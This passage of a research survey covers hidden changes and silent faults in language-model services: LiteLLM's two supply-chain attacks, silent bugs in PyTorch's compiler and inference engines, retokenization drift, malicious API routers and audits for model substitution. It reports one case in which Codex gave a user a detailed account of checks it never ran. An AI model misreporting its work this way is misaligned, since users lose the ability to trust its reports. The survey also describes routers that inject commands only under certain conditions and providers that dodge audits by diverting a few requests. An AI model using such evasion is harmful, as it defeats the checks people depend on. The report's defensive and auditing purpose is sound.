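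*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran as part of its build process. LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, so its build used a malicious one. The scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials because they were in the same environment. The attackers then uploaded their packages directly to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub, so even a careful review of that code would not have revealed the attack.

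The maintainers said the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the figure down into the time before the first report and the time it took to respond. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically, which helps explain why the malware spread so quickly.

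A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM included a file that ran every time Python started. The malware started Python, which ran the file again, and so on until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the problem to the file. Willison (2026) quotes the transcript of the user's investigation, which found the same file in a fresh copy downloaded from PyPI and opened in an isolated environment.

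Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, reached a similar number but stressed that the number measured exposure and that not all of these organisations had a confirmed breach.

After March, the maintainers separated the stages of their build process and began signing their container images, the ready-to-run copies of the gateway. These changes did not prevent a second attack. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. Users can tell from a signature which system produced a file, but not whether that system started from the right source code.

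LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had taken access tokens from the logs of an internal deployment, perhaps through a recently patched vulnerability. Two days later it published a different explanation. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May. It removed the file but never revoked the key, and in October the attacker used it to gain control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) adds that a few days before the malicious version came out on 21 October, LiteLLM had relaxed its rules to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers.

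The attacker deleted some of the build records. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the surviving records listed Berri-AI/litellm as the release's source instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the official source code for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware. Comparing the package with the source code could therefore have exposed both attacks. The maintainers made this comparison for their older releases after the March attack.

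Wiz, a cloud security company, reported about 49,000 downloads in October. The malware again collected credentials, including login files for Codex and Claude, and tried to copy the provider keys that LiteLLM gateways store in their databases. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Tech Trenches quotes the maintainers' conclusion that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", the keys that let someone run models at another customer's expense.

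None of these reports describes any rewriting of prompts, replies or tool calls in March or October, but that does not prove it never happened. Malicious code running inside a gateway can alter whatever passes through, and researchers have found malicious routers by measuring them from outside. The October version regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of further code to download and run. The file was empty when the security firm Socket looked at it on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later. If a gateway altered only a few calls, its operator would need logs from both sides of the gateway to prove the changes.

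In July 2026, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 accidentally rewrote calls that they passed from Claude Code to Amazon Bedrock, moving every system message from its place in the conversation to the top of the request. Requests still succeeded, and LiteLLM reports that the replies were correct. The only symptoms were less reuse of earlier computation, which the changed order prevented, and higher bills. Among the customers who reported the problem, the rate of reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams spent two to three times as much for the same work.

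### Who could have seen the changes

| Change | Who made it | Who could have seen it at the time | Evidence of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened answers from Fable 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | The original system card |
| Rerouting in Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI, users of the alpha version, and anyone who read the request logs | The model name in the server's response |
| LiteLLM malware, March | Attackers with stolen publishing credentials | Anyone who compared the package with its source code | An extra file in the installed package |
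| LiteLLM malware, October | Attackers using the maintainers' release system | Anyone who compared the package with its source code | The wrong repository name in the build records |

Outsiders could check the attackers' hidden changes more thoroughly than anything Anthropic or OpenAI did openly as a matter of policy. A malicious package has to sit on the victim's computer, where anyone with access can open it and compare it with the public source code. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, so Codex users could see the switch to GPT-5.2 only because OpenAI's server reported it truthfully, and the public knew about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic had written about it.

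Anthropic's reversal is hard to verify for the same reason. Developers learn that a safeguard acted on their request when they see a notice that Opus 4.8 has taken over, but when no notice appears, they still have to take Anthropic's word that Fable 5 answered with its full capabilities.

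## Studies of reported bugs in compilers and other model software

Outsiders know about faults in a hosted model mostly from what the provider discloses. But much of the software that runs language models is open source, and its users report bugs in public. Researchers have sorted thousands of these reports to learn which mistakes recur and how many produce a wrong result without an error message.

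PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build and run neural networks, includes a compiler that they switch on by calling a function named torch.compile. They can also run the same model without the compiler, more slowly, and compare the compiled version with this original.

### Wrong outputs from PyTorch's compiler

PyTorch's developers label some bug reports as high priority. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 296 such reports in the year to 19 April 2025, of which 138 concerned the compiler. In 57 of those 138, a compiled model gave wrong outputs without an exception, a crash or a warning, which made these bugs almost as common as crashes.

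According to Li and colleagues, one such bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training, so the model's performance dropped sharply. The bug report they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which refers only to a change in the evaluations run during training.

To study wrong outputs in detail, the researchers collected 2,542 closed reports mentioning torch.compile from a two-year period. They removed 581 feature requests and calls for help, 379 reports that were not about compiler bugs, and 1,329 that described other symptoms, such as crashes. Of the remaining 253, they excluded 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates, and 10 with no clear cause, leaving 116 confirmed bugs.

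Requiring developers to confirm a bug excludes behaviour they consider normal. A case like Anthropic's precision mismatch would probably not have counted, because the compiler did what its documentation allowed, but the top-k fault would have.

Operators, the individual mathematical functions that make up a model, account for 44 of the 116 bugs (37.9%). The compiler breaks complicated operators into simpler ones and writes code for a particular chip. One bug affected a function called polygamma, which takes a whole number n. The correct code uses a separate, more accurate method when n is 1, but the compiler's code used the general method instead, which made the rounding errors larger than they should have been.

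Another 39 bugs (33.6%) concern memory. PyTorch saves space by letting two variables refer to the same stored numbers, so a change made through one variable must also appear in the other. In one case, a program created a variable y that shared memory with x, then replaced the numbers in y with their absolute values. The compiled program changed y but not x.

The compiler also has to record a program's operations as a graph before it can optimise them, and 23 bugs (19.8%) arose at this stage. It reuses a recorded graph on later runs if certain conditions still hold. One model counted its own runs and returned the next number from a list each time:

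Correct output: 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

Compiled output: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5

The compiler's conditions for reusing a graph did not include the counter, so it reused an outdated graph. A test that stopped after four runs would not have revealed the error.

The remaining ten bugs had other causes, such as settings that made a second compiler round numbers differently.

### Differential testing and its blind spots

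In *differential testing*, a tester runs the original and the compiled version of a model on the same input and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the two versions should agree. Because rounding makes small differences normal, a typical test accepts a compiled number if

|compiled − original| ≤ a + r × |original|

where a and r are small tolerances that the tester chooses. If the tolerances are too loose, real errors pass. If they are too tight, harmless rounding raises false alarms.

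Two versions can also pass a test that allows small numerical differences and still make different decisions. In the earlier example of two tokens with almost equal probabilities, rounding from 32 to 16 bits changed each probability by 0.0006 or less. A test with a tolerance of 0.001 would accept these changes, even though token A was no longer more probable than token B.

Li and colleagues tested five existing tools that supply test programs for compilers, mostly by generating them automatically. Their benchmark used 77 of their 116 bugs, those that had an identifiable fix and that they could reproduce on a released version of PyTorch with ordinary hardware. A tool got credit for a bug if at least one of its test programs failed before the fix and passed after it.

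| Family | Bugs in the benchmark | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 33 | 17 |
| Memory | 22 | 6 |
| Graph | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 26 (33.8%) |

The two best tools, NeuRI and WhiteFox, found 12 bugs each. The tools may have found other bugs, but Li and colleagues did not count any outside the benchmark.

Most of the misses came from the choice of test programs. For 13 of the 16 operator bugs that all five tools missed, at least one tool tested the affected operator, but not with the extreme or unusual values that trigger the bug. The tools also tested nearly all the memory operations involved, but not on variables that shared memory in complicated ways. Triggering eleven of the graph bugs required ordinary Python logic or changes to the program's environment, which the generated programs rarely included.

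The other four graph bugs required a different testing procedure. The tools usually run a compiled model once, and a bug like the one with the counter cannot appear in a single run. Comparing six runs of each version would have revealed the counter bug.

Li and colleagues then built their own tool, AlignGuard, which uses old bugs to look for new ones. A language model reads a bug report, the fix and the researchers' classification of the bug, then writes rules for altering test programs, such as changing the stored numbers wherever two variables share memory. A smaller model applies the rules to 341 of PyTorch's own tests, none of which had revealed a wrong output before. After the researchers removed false alarms and duplicates by hand, 23 new bugs remained. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, fixed 10 and marked 14 as high priority.

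One of the new bugs appears in a program of four lines. The program doubles a table of numbers, x, and joins it to another table to make a larger one, c. It then swaps the first two columns of c and adds x to them. When x starts as [[0, 1], [2, 3]], doubling it gives [[0, 2], [4, 6]], and the results should be:

Correct output: [[2, 2], [10, 10]]

Compiled output: [[4, 0], [12, 8]]

The wrong answer is what the program would produce if the swap had changed x as well as c.

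AlignGuard's rules came from the same bug reports as the benchmark, so the new bugs are a fairer test of it than the benchmark would have been. Nobody had reported these 23 bugs, so the 116 reports were an incomplete count.

### Errors that a comparison cannot reveal

Differential testing works only if one of the two versions is right. Errors in the original library appear in both.

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) studied such errors in Keras, a programming interface to the TensorFlow library. Three reviewers independently read 1,168 closed bug reports and eventually agreed on 77 reproducible bugs that caused wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. In one, a small model classified all four of its examples correctly, but after the user saved and reloaded it, its accuracy fell to 50%, the level expected from guessing between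 two classes. The user could see the drop because they had a score from before saving. Tambon and colleagues point out that without an error message, users may assume the fault is in their own code.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended this classification to nine types of silent bug in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*. They argued that eight of the types have no general test of correctness, because the right result depends on what a function is for, what inputs it gets and which other functions the program calls. The exception is an error in the gradient, the set of numbers a training program uses to adjust a model. A tester can check a gradient by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how much the output changes.

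They consider comparing compiled and uncompiled versions only a partial test, because it catches numerical differences but not other unwanted behaviour. For example, some PyTorch functions unexpectedly changed a global setting that controls whether the library computes gradients. The functions did this on both ordinary processors and graphics chips, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

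The argument is about practicality and does not prove that testing is impossible. A developer can write a correct test for any one function, but covering nine types of bug in 100,000 test programs would take 900,000 separate tests. Even a mathematical proof about a compiler needs an exact statement of the right result.

Zhang and colleagues automated part of this work with a tool called TransFuzz. It takes a known bug, looks for functions that do a similar job, and has a language model write a test for each one. In PyTorch it found 31 silent bugs, 74% of which had existed for more than three years. Comparing CPU and GPU outputs could not have detected 96% of the 31 bugs. A language model also helps decide whether an odd result is a bug, so that decision can be wrong.

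### Inference engines and agent programs

An inference engine, such as vLLM, is the software that loads a model and answers requests. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled closed bug reports up to December 2024 from each of five engines and classified 929 bugs.

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
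| A feature fails | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 6% |
| Hang | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

The symptom counts add up to 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. The shares describe the sample better than they describe the engines' bugs as a whole, because Liu and colleagues sampled the smaller collections more heavily. They kept 124 of llama.cpp's 184 reports but only 290 of vLLM's 1,200.

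The 1% for silent errors is also misleadingly low. Liu and colleagues used this label for hidden defects, such as a tool that converted a broken model file without giving a warning. Many of the unexpected outputs would count as silent in the PyTorch study, because the engine kept running and returned a wrong result.

In 102 cases the engine produced unexpected tokens. The text was garbled in 37, meaningless in 20, far too short or long in 15, and repetitive in 13. In the other 17, two setups that should have produced the same output did not. So in 85 of the 102 cases, a user could tell from the reply alone that something was wrong. No category covers fluent answers that are slightly worse than they should be. Engines may well cause such answers, but users have little reason to report them. Faulty tokenization caused twelve bugs in the whole study, including one that split the word "china"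 incorrectly.

Failures in agent programs are harder to notice. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the agent program handles it badly. They started with 32,373 reports about Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering, they read 3,037 reports by hand and found 255 such bugs. In 108 of them, the agent seemed to work normally but gave a wrong result.

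In one report, Codex had edited several files in a Java project when it shortened its conversation history to a summary to save space. The summary left out the edits. The model then made a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. The edits were still on disk, so someone could tell what had happened only by comparing the files with the conversation.

The model gave another Codex user a detailed account of checks it said it had carried out, including starting a program and inspecting its network traffic. The agent program had no record of these tool calls, and the user had never given the model access to the tools. The model had issued no commands, so no software layer could have altered them. The log of tool calls showed that the account was false, but a reader could not have told this from the reply alone.

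Silent errors made up 56 of the 82 Codex bugs but only 5 of the 47 in LangChain, where 37 were crashes. Many LangChain crashes occurred because the toolkit could not parse a model's reply and stopped, which is inconvenient but lets the developer see that something went wrong.

Two other studies of agent software select their data differently. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers 409 bugs with confirmed fixes in five frameworks and lists mismanaged context among the causes. *When Agents Fail* (2026) starts from 2,929 online posts and keeps the 951 relevant ones.

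These collections help people who write tests, because they show which mistakes recur and what triggers them. Like the companies' postmortems, they miss faults that nobody noticed or reported. They also give no rate of faults per request, because nobody knows how many requests the software handled correctly in the same period. The researchers' filters exclude more bugs. Chen, Chen and colleagues kept only reports with comments from other people or a proposed code change, so a fault that puzzled a single user would usually be excluded.

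The studies' different filters and definitions also make the shares hard to compare. Silent errors are 42% of the bugs in agent programs and 1% of those in inference engines, but agent programs do not necessarily fail silently 42 times as often.

### Text that comes back as different tokens

To estimate how often errors occur, researchers have to check a sample of ordinary outputs, including those that nobody complained about. They have done this for what the vLLM project calls retokenization drift. An agent program usually stores a model's reply as text, and the server converts it back into tokens on the next turn. This conversion can turn the tokens H and AVING into HAV and ING, as in the earlier example.

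LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) explains that the text can change too. If a model writes a tool call without spaces after its commas and colons, the server may store the call as structured data and print it with spaces on the next turn. Some templates also remove any reasoning the model wrote before the last user message. Some agent programs present the output of every command as a user message, so with these templates each command erases the reasoning that led to it. The effect resembles Claude Code's March 2026 bug, but here the template is working as designed.

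Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often the tokens change while the text stays the same. They sampled 2,048 replies from each of four models in three settings, one with addition problems and two with school mathematics, and converted every reply to text and back to tokens. For the smallest model, 4.1% of replies in one mathematics setting and 5.2% in the other had different tokens afterward. The figure was 0.39% or less for every other combination of model and setting. The changes affected at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting.

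Small rates add up over a long session. LMSYS puts a typical coding task at 30 to 50 turns. If 5.2% of replies changed independently of one another, the chance of at least one change in 50 turns would be:

1 − 0.948^50 ≈ 0.93

At 0.05%, a rate more typical of the larger models in the study, the chance would be about 2.5%. Both figures are rough because agents write code and tool calls rather than answers to mathematics problems.

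Changes to the text itself are probably more common. Dong and Qin constructed six conversations and nine tool calls to test for such changes. Applying the template again altered the text of four conversations, and rebuilding the tool calls altered all nine. Because they chose these cases themselves, the results show how easily the text changes but don't measure how often this happens in practice.

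This problem most worries engineers who train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and the trainer makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. If the trainer converts stored text back into tokens, it may adjust the probability of tokens that the model never chose. Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 into two pieces without changing the text. This changed a single training update 0.556 times as much as replacing the whole batch of examples with a different one did.

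The effect on the finished model is less clear. They trained 18 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero. Both experiments also changed a far larger share of tokens than the 0.08% found in ordinary replies.

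In *T1*, a report on a coding agent from Tencent, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prevented the problem by training on the exact tokens that the model had produced. In every layer, their model sends each token through 8 of 256 small networks, called experts, and slight rounding differences can change which ones it uses. They also recorded these choices when the model ran and repeated them in training. Together, the two measures reduced the average gap between the server's and the trainer's log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013. This combined figure does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tokens.

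Keeping the tokens also makes it possible to check the template. LMSYS compares the stored tokens with those the template would produce from the full list of messages. The role markers and all text the model did not write must match exactly, though the check ignores differences in how the same text is split into tokens. It records differences in the model's own messages but does not count them as failures, because models do not always follow the template's format.

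Exact tokens help less once an agent program replaces its history with a summary, as Codex does, because the model's input then no longer matches the tokens it produced. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last replacement as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In a long session, that can leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

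## Measurements of live services from the outside

Researchers also test live services from the outside, whether or not anyone has complained. They see only the inputs and outputs and have to infer the rest. They have looked mainly for tool calls that a router altered on the way back to the customer, and for replies from a different model than the one the customer requested.

### Bait sent through 428 routers

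Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that required shell commands, package installations and file changes. They carried out every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and sorted them into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice. Crosley (2026) describes the procedure in detail in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

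The researchers could not see what the model had originally written, so they had to recognise an alteration by its content and effects. They counted a router as malicious only if it had replaced a command or a software package with one that an attacker controlled. This strict definition reduces false accusations, but it excludes subtler changes, such as deleting a safety check from a command.

The researchers also passed secrets through the routers as bait. Some were keys to Amazon's cloud service whose use they could trace, and one was the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50.

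| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used bait cloud credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the bait wallet | 0 | 1 |

The rows overlap, so their sum is not the number of malicious routers. The two routers that acted only under certain conditions are among the eight free ones that injected code. One waited until it had handled 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only in Rust or Go projects where the agent seemed to be running commands without asking for approval. Ten test requests on a Python project would not have exposed either router. Other routers may have had conditions that the researchers never met, so nine is a minimum.

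Seventeen is also a minimum, because an operator can copy a credential and keep it for later without leaving a trace. The bait doesn't always identify the thief, either. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that a request can pass through several routers, and the customer configures only the first. Any of them could have read the key.

Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) were malicious, but this is not the chance that any given router is malicious, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and it did not include routers that large companies run for themselves. The paid group is also small, with one malicious router out of 28. Even if those 28 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%, which is too wide a range to show whether paying makes a customer safer.

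A router whose operator means no harm can also send customers' traffic over an unsafe route. The researchers set up poorly secured routers, which other people found and began sending traffic through. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was running commands without asking for approval, so an altered command would probably have run immediately.

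### Defences on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tried three defences that a customer can install without help from the router or the model provider. A policy gate blocks commands that download from a website or install a package unless that website or package is on an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns or unusually random text. An append-only log records every request and response, with a hash (a short code computed from the data) that would reveal a later change to the record.

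| Defence | Replaced commands caught | Replaced packages caught | Conditional attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | None (records only) | None (records only) | None (records only) | None |

These figures come from tool calls that the researchers generated, not from the 428 routers. Real traffic would contain far fewer attacks, so false alarms would matter more. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, anomaly screening of 100,000 calls would catch 89 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 6,700 harmless calls, so only one alert in 76 would be real. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the replaced packages.

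The gate had a perfect score in the first test but missed every attack in a second, where the attacker knew about the gate and used only approved sources. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) found that a whitelist was much weaker even when the attacker did not know about it. On three software repair tasks, the whitelist stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of the 400 malicious injections in each setting. Having a language model review the calls worked well with some models and badly with others.

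The log makes it possible to find out afterwards which sessions passed through a bad router, and each entry takes only about 1.26 kilobytes. It blocks nothing, and it cannot show what the model wrote before the router received it. A customer could check that only if the provider signed its tool calls, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

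A provider or router can also leave tool calls unchanged but answer with a cheaper model. Early auditors looked for changes in behaviour without assuming that anyone was hiding them. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tracked ChatGPT's abilities over time, and in 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared hosted models' replies with those of reference copies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods still work when the provider tries to avoid detection.

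Gao, Liang and Guestrin's method is a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether two sets of replies come from the same probability distribution. The customer collects replies x from a trusted copy of the model and replies y from the service, using the same prompts and settings. A function k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test then compares how similar replies are within each set and between the sets:

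D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If both sets come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. Take a prompt with a one-word answer, to which the real model replies "heads" half the time and a substitute does so 80% of the time. Two replies from the real model agree with probability 0.5, two from the substitute with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5:

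D = 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18

Chance alone can push D above zero in a small sample. To allow for this, the customer pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating the split many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the difference is statistically significant.

A provider can defeat this test by diverting only some requests to the substitute. If it diverts a share e of requests, the difference between the two distributions is multiplied by e, and D is multiplied by e². Diverting 20% of requests in the example reduces D from 0.18 to 0.0072, which is easy to mistake for chance.

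Cai and colleagues found the same weakness with real models. For each of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, they mixed the model's replies with replies from a version quantized to 8 bits. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized version, the test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would falsely flag a service that used only the original model. For smaller models, the test usually missed the substitution even when every reply came from the quantized version.

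Other text-only methods had similar trouble. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because a line in the system prompt can change the answer.

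Benchmark scores also did not reveal mild quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%. A provider that recognises a published benchmark can also send those questions to the model it claims to serve and everything else to a cheaper one. If the provider does not disclose the temperature setting, it can blame a low score on it.

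The best software method in the study compares token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. These probabilities change noticeably when the model's weights change, so they can reveal even quantization. However, they also vary slightly between chips and between serving programs. The customer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out most closed models, and a provider can stop returning the probabilities.

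### How many queries an audit needs

A customer who suspects that a service diverts some requests to another model must decide how many test queries to send. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) calculate this number in advance for an audit they call IRIS. The audit asks the service for random digits or other short random strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way, for example towards certain digits. A classifier trained on replies from known models scores how unusual each reply would be for the advertised model, and a reply that scores above a set limit counts as a "tell".

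Suppose the service diverts a share e of requests, and a diverted reply produces a tell with probability q. Ignoring tells from the real model for now, each query reveals the substitution with probability eq. If the queries are independent, the probability that all m replies look clean is

(1 − eq)^m ≤ exp(−eqm)

To keep the chance of missing the substitution below d, the customer needs exp(−eqm) to be no larger than d. Taking logarithms gives

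m = ln(1/d) / (eq)

With 10% of requests diverted, a tell in 30% of diverted replies and a 5% chance of a miss,

m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 100

If the service diverted only 1% of requests, the customer would need about 1,000 queries.

Unfortunately, the real model also produces an odd reply now and then. If it does so with probability a, a customer who raises the alarm at the first tell will accuse an honest service with probability

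1 − (1 − a)^m

For a = 1% and 100 queries, this is 63%. To keep it below 5%, the customer needs a limit that the real model exceeds only about once in 2,000 replies. A stricter limit usually also lowers q.

The customer can instead count the tells and raise the alarm only if the count reaches a cut-off. In the same example, an honest service produces one tell per 100 queries on average, and the diverting service produces about four. A cut-off of four keeps false alarms below 2% but misses the diverting service 45% of the time. Reducing both error rates to about 5% would take roughly 300 queries and a new cut-off.

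When the substitute resembles the real model so closely that no single reply reveals it, the customer has to detect a small shift in the overall distribution of replies. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e, where e is the share of queries diverted to the substitute. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the audit needs 100 times as many queries instead of ten times as many.

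Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 models accessed through OpenRouter. They mixed real replies from pairs of models to imitate a service that diverts some requests to a substitute. For the typical pair, reliably telling honest from mixed replies took about 64 queries when 5% of replies came from the substitute, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Each doubling of the substitute's share halved the number of queries, as the formula predicts.

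Those numbers come from ranking honest and mixed samples against each other. A practical audit has to set its alarm threshold beforehand, and the one tested used 80 queries. With 30% of replies diverted, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. But the 85% covers only 218 of the 272 model pairs, leaving out 54 that were too hard to separate, often because the models were closely related. If the audit missed all of those, its detection rate over every pair would be 68%. A provider that wanted a convincing substitute would probably choose a closely related model.

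The formula also holds only if the service diverts test queries as often as ordinary ones. Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Fable 5 applied only to requests about developing frontier models, so a million requests for random digits would not have revealed it. A provider could also recognise the test and answer it with the real model. IRIS ignores changes in temperature and reasoning effort, on the grounds that a gateway that charges by the token gains no extra profit from them. A customer may still care about them, as Claude Code's users did when Anthropic lowered the default effort.

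### Audits of resellers and gateways

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the makers do not offer it. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. Some published results may therefore describe a different model from the one the paper names.

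The researchers used LLMmap to test eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. The model advertised as GPT-5 at two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the DeepSeek reasoning model at two services resembled DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

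The researchers checked the method on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three not. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The two-sample test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would be wrongly flagged on average, so such errors are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches. But some of the mismatches are hard to explain as fraud. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o and another's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5, and a reseller does not save money by supplying the more expensive model.

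The largest drop in quality occurred at three resellers' endpoints where LLMmap found the right model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical exam, through the official service, but only about 37% through each reseller. The resellers may have changed a setting or cut replies short, but the measurements cannot establish the cause.

In the reverse case, LLMmap matched one service's GPT-4o-mini to Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on GPQA, close enough to GPT-4o-mini's 44.61% that a customer who had tested only with GPQA would have seen nothing suspicious. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

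Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call an endpoint's claim deceptive when its replies match another model, but they do not infer that the operator meant to deceive. They also do not extend their results to the 14 services they did not test.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways. They trained a classifier for each model on features such as the correctness of an answer, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the reply. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5. The classifier recognised at least 89% of replies from five of them as GPT-5, but less than 50% from three others, with a low of 13%.

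They also held 25-turn conversations in which they gave the model a profession and a favourite toy, later changed the toy, and at the end asked about both. A gateway that secretly shortens the history should fail this test. OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed every check in five runs, and several gateways did not. The smaller GPT-4o-mini usually failed the final checks even on OpenAI's service, so a customer who tested only the gateway could easily blame the gateway for the model's errors.

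Bills were easier to check, because Lin and colleagues could calculate the expected charge from the number of tokens used and each gateway's published prices. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much. Response times were less informative. One gateway took between 6 and 273 seconds to answer mathematics questions, which they interpreted as a possible sign of switching between models, but a busy server could produce the same pattern. The study covers one short period and does not name the gateways, so customers cannot use it to choose a gateway.

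### A model maker's tests of other hosts

The maker of an open model can compare other companies' versions with its own. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sent the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to other hosts of its Kimi K2 models. It measured schema accuracy, the share of tool calls whose arguments fit the tool's definition. It also measured how often a host's model called a tool on the same requests as the official one:

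F = 2B / (2B + H + O)

Here B is the number of requests on which both called a tool, H the number on which only the host's model did, and O the number on which only the official model did. Even the official service does not agree perfectly with itself, because sampling is random. Over repeated runs of one version of K2 it averaged 84% and never fell below 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 80%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

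| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 100% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 71.96% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

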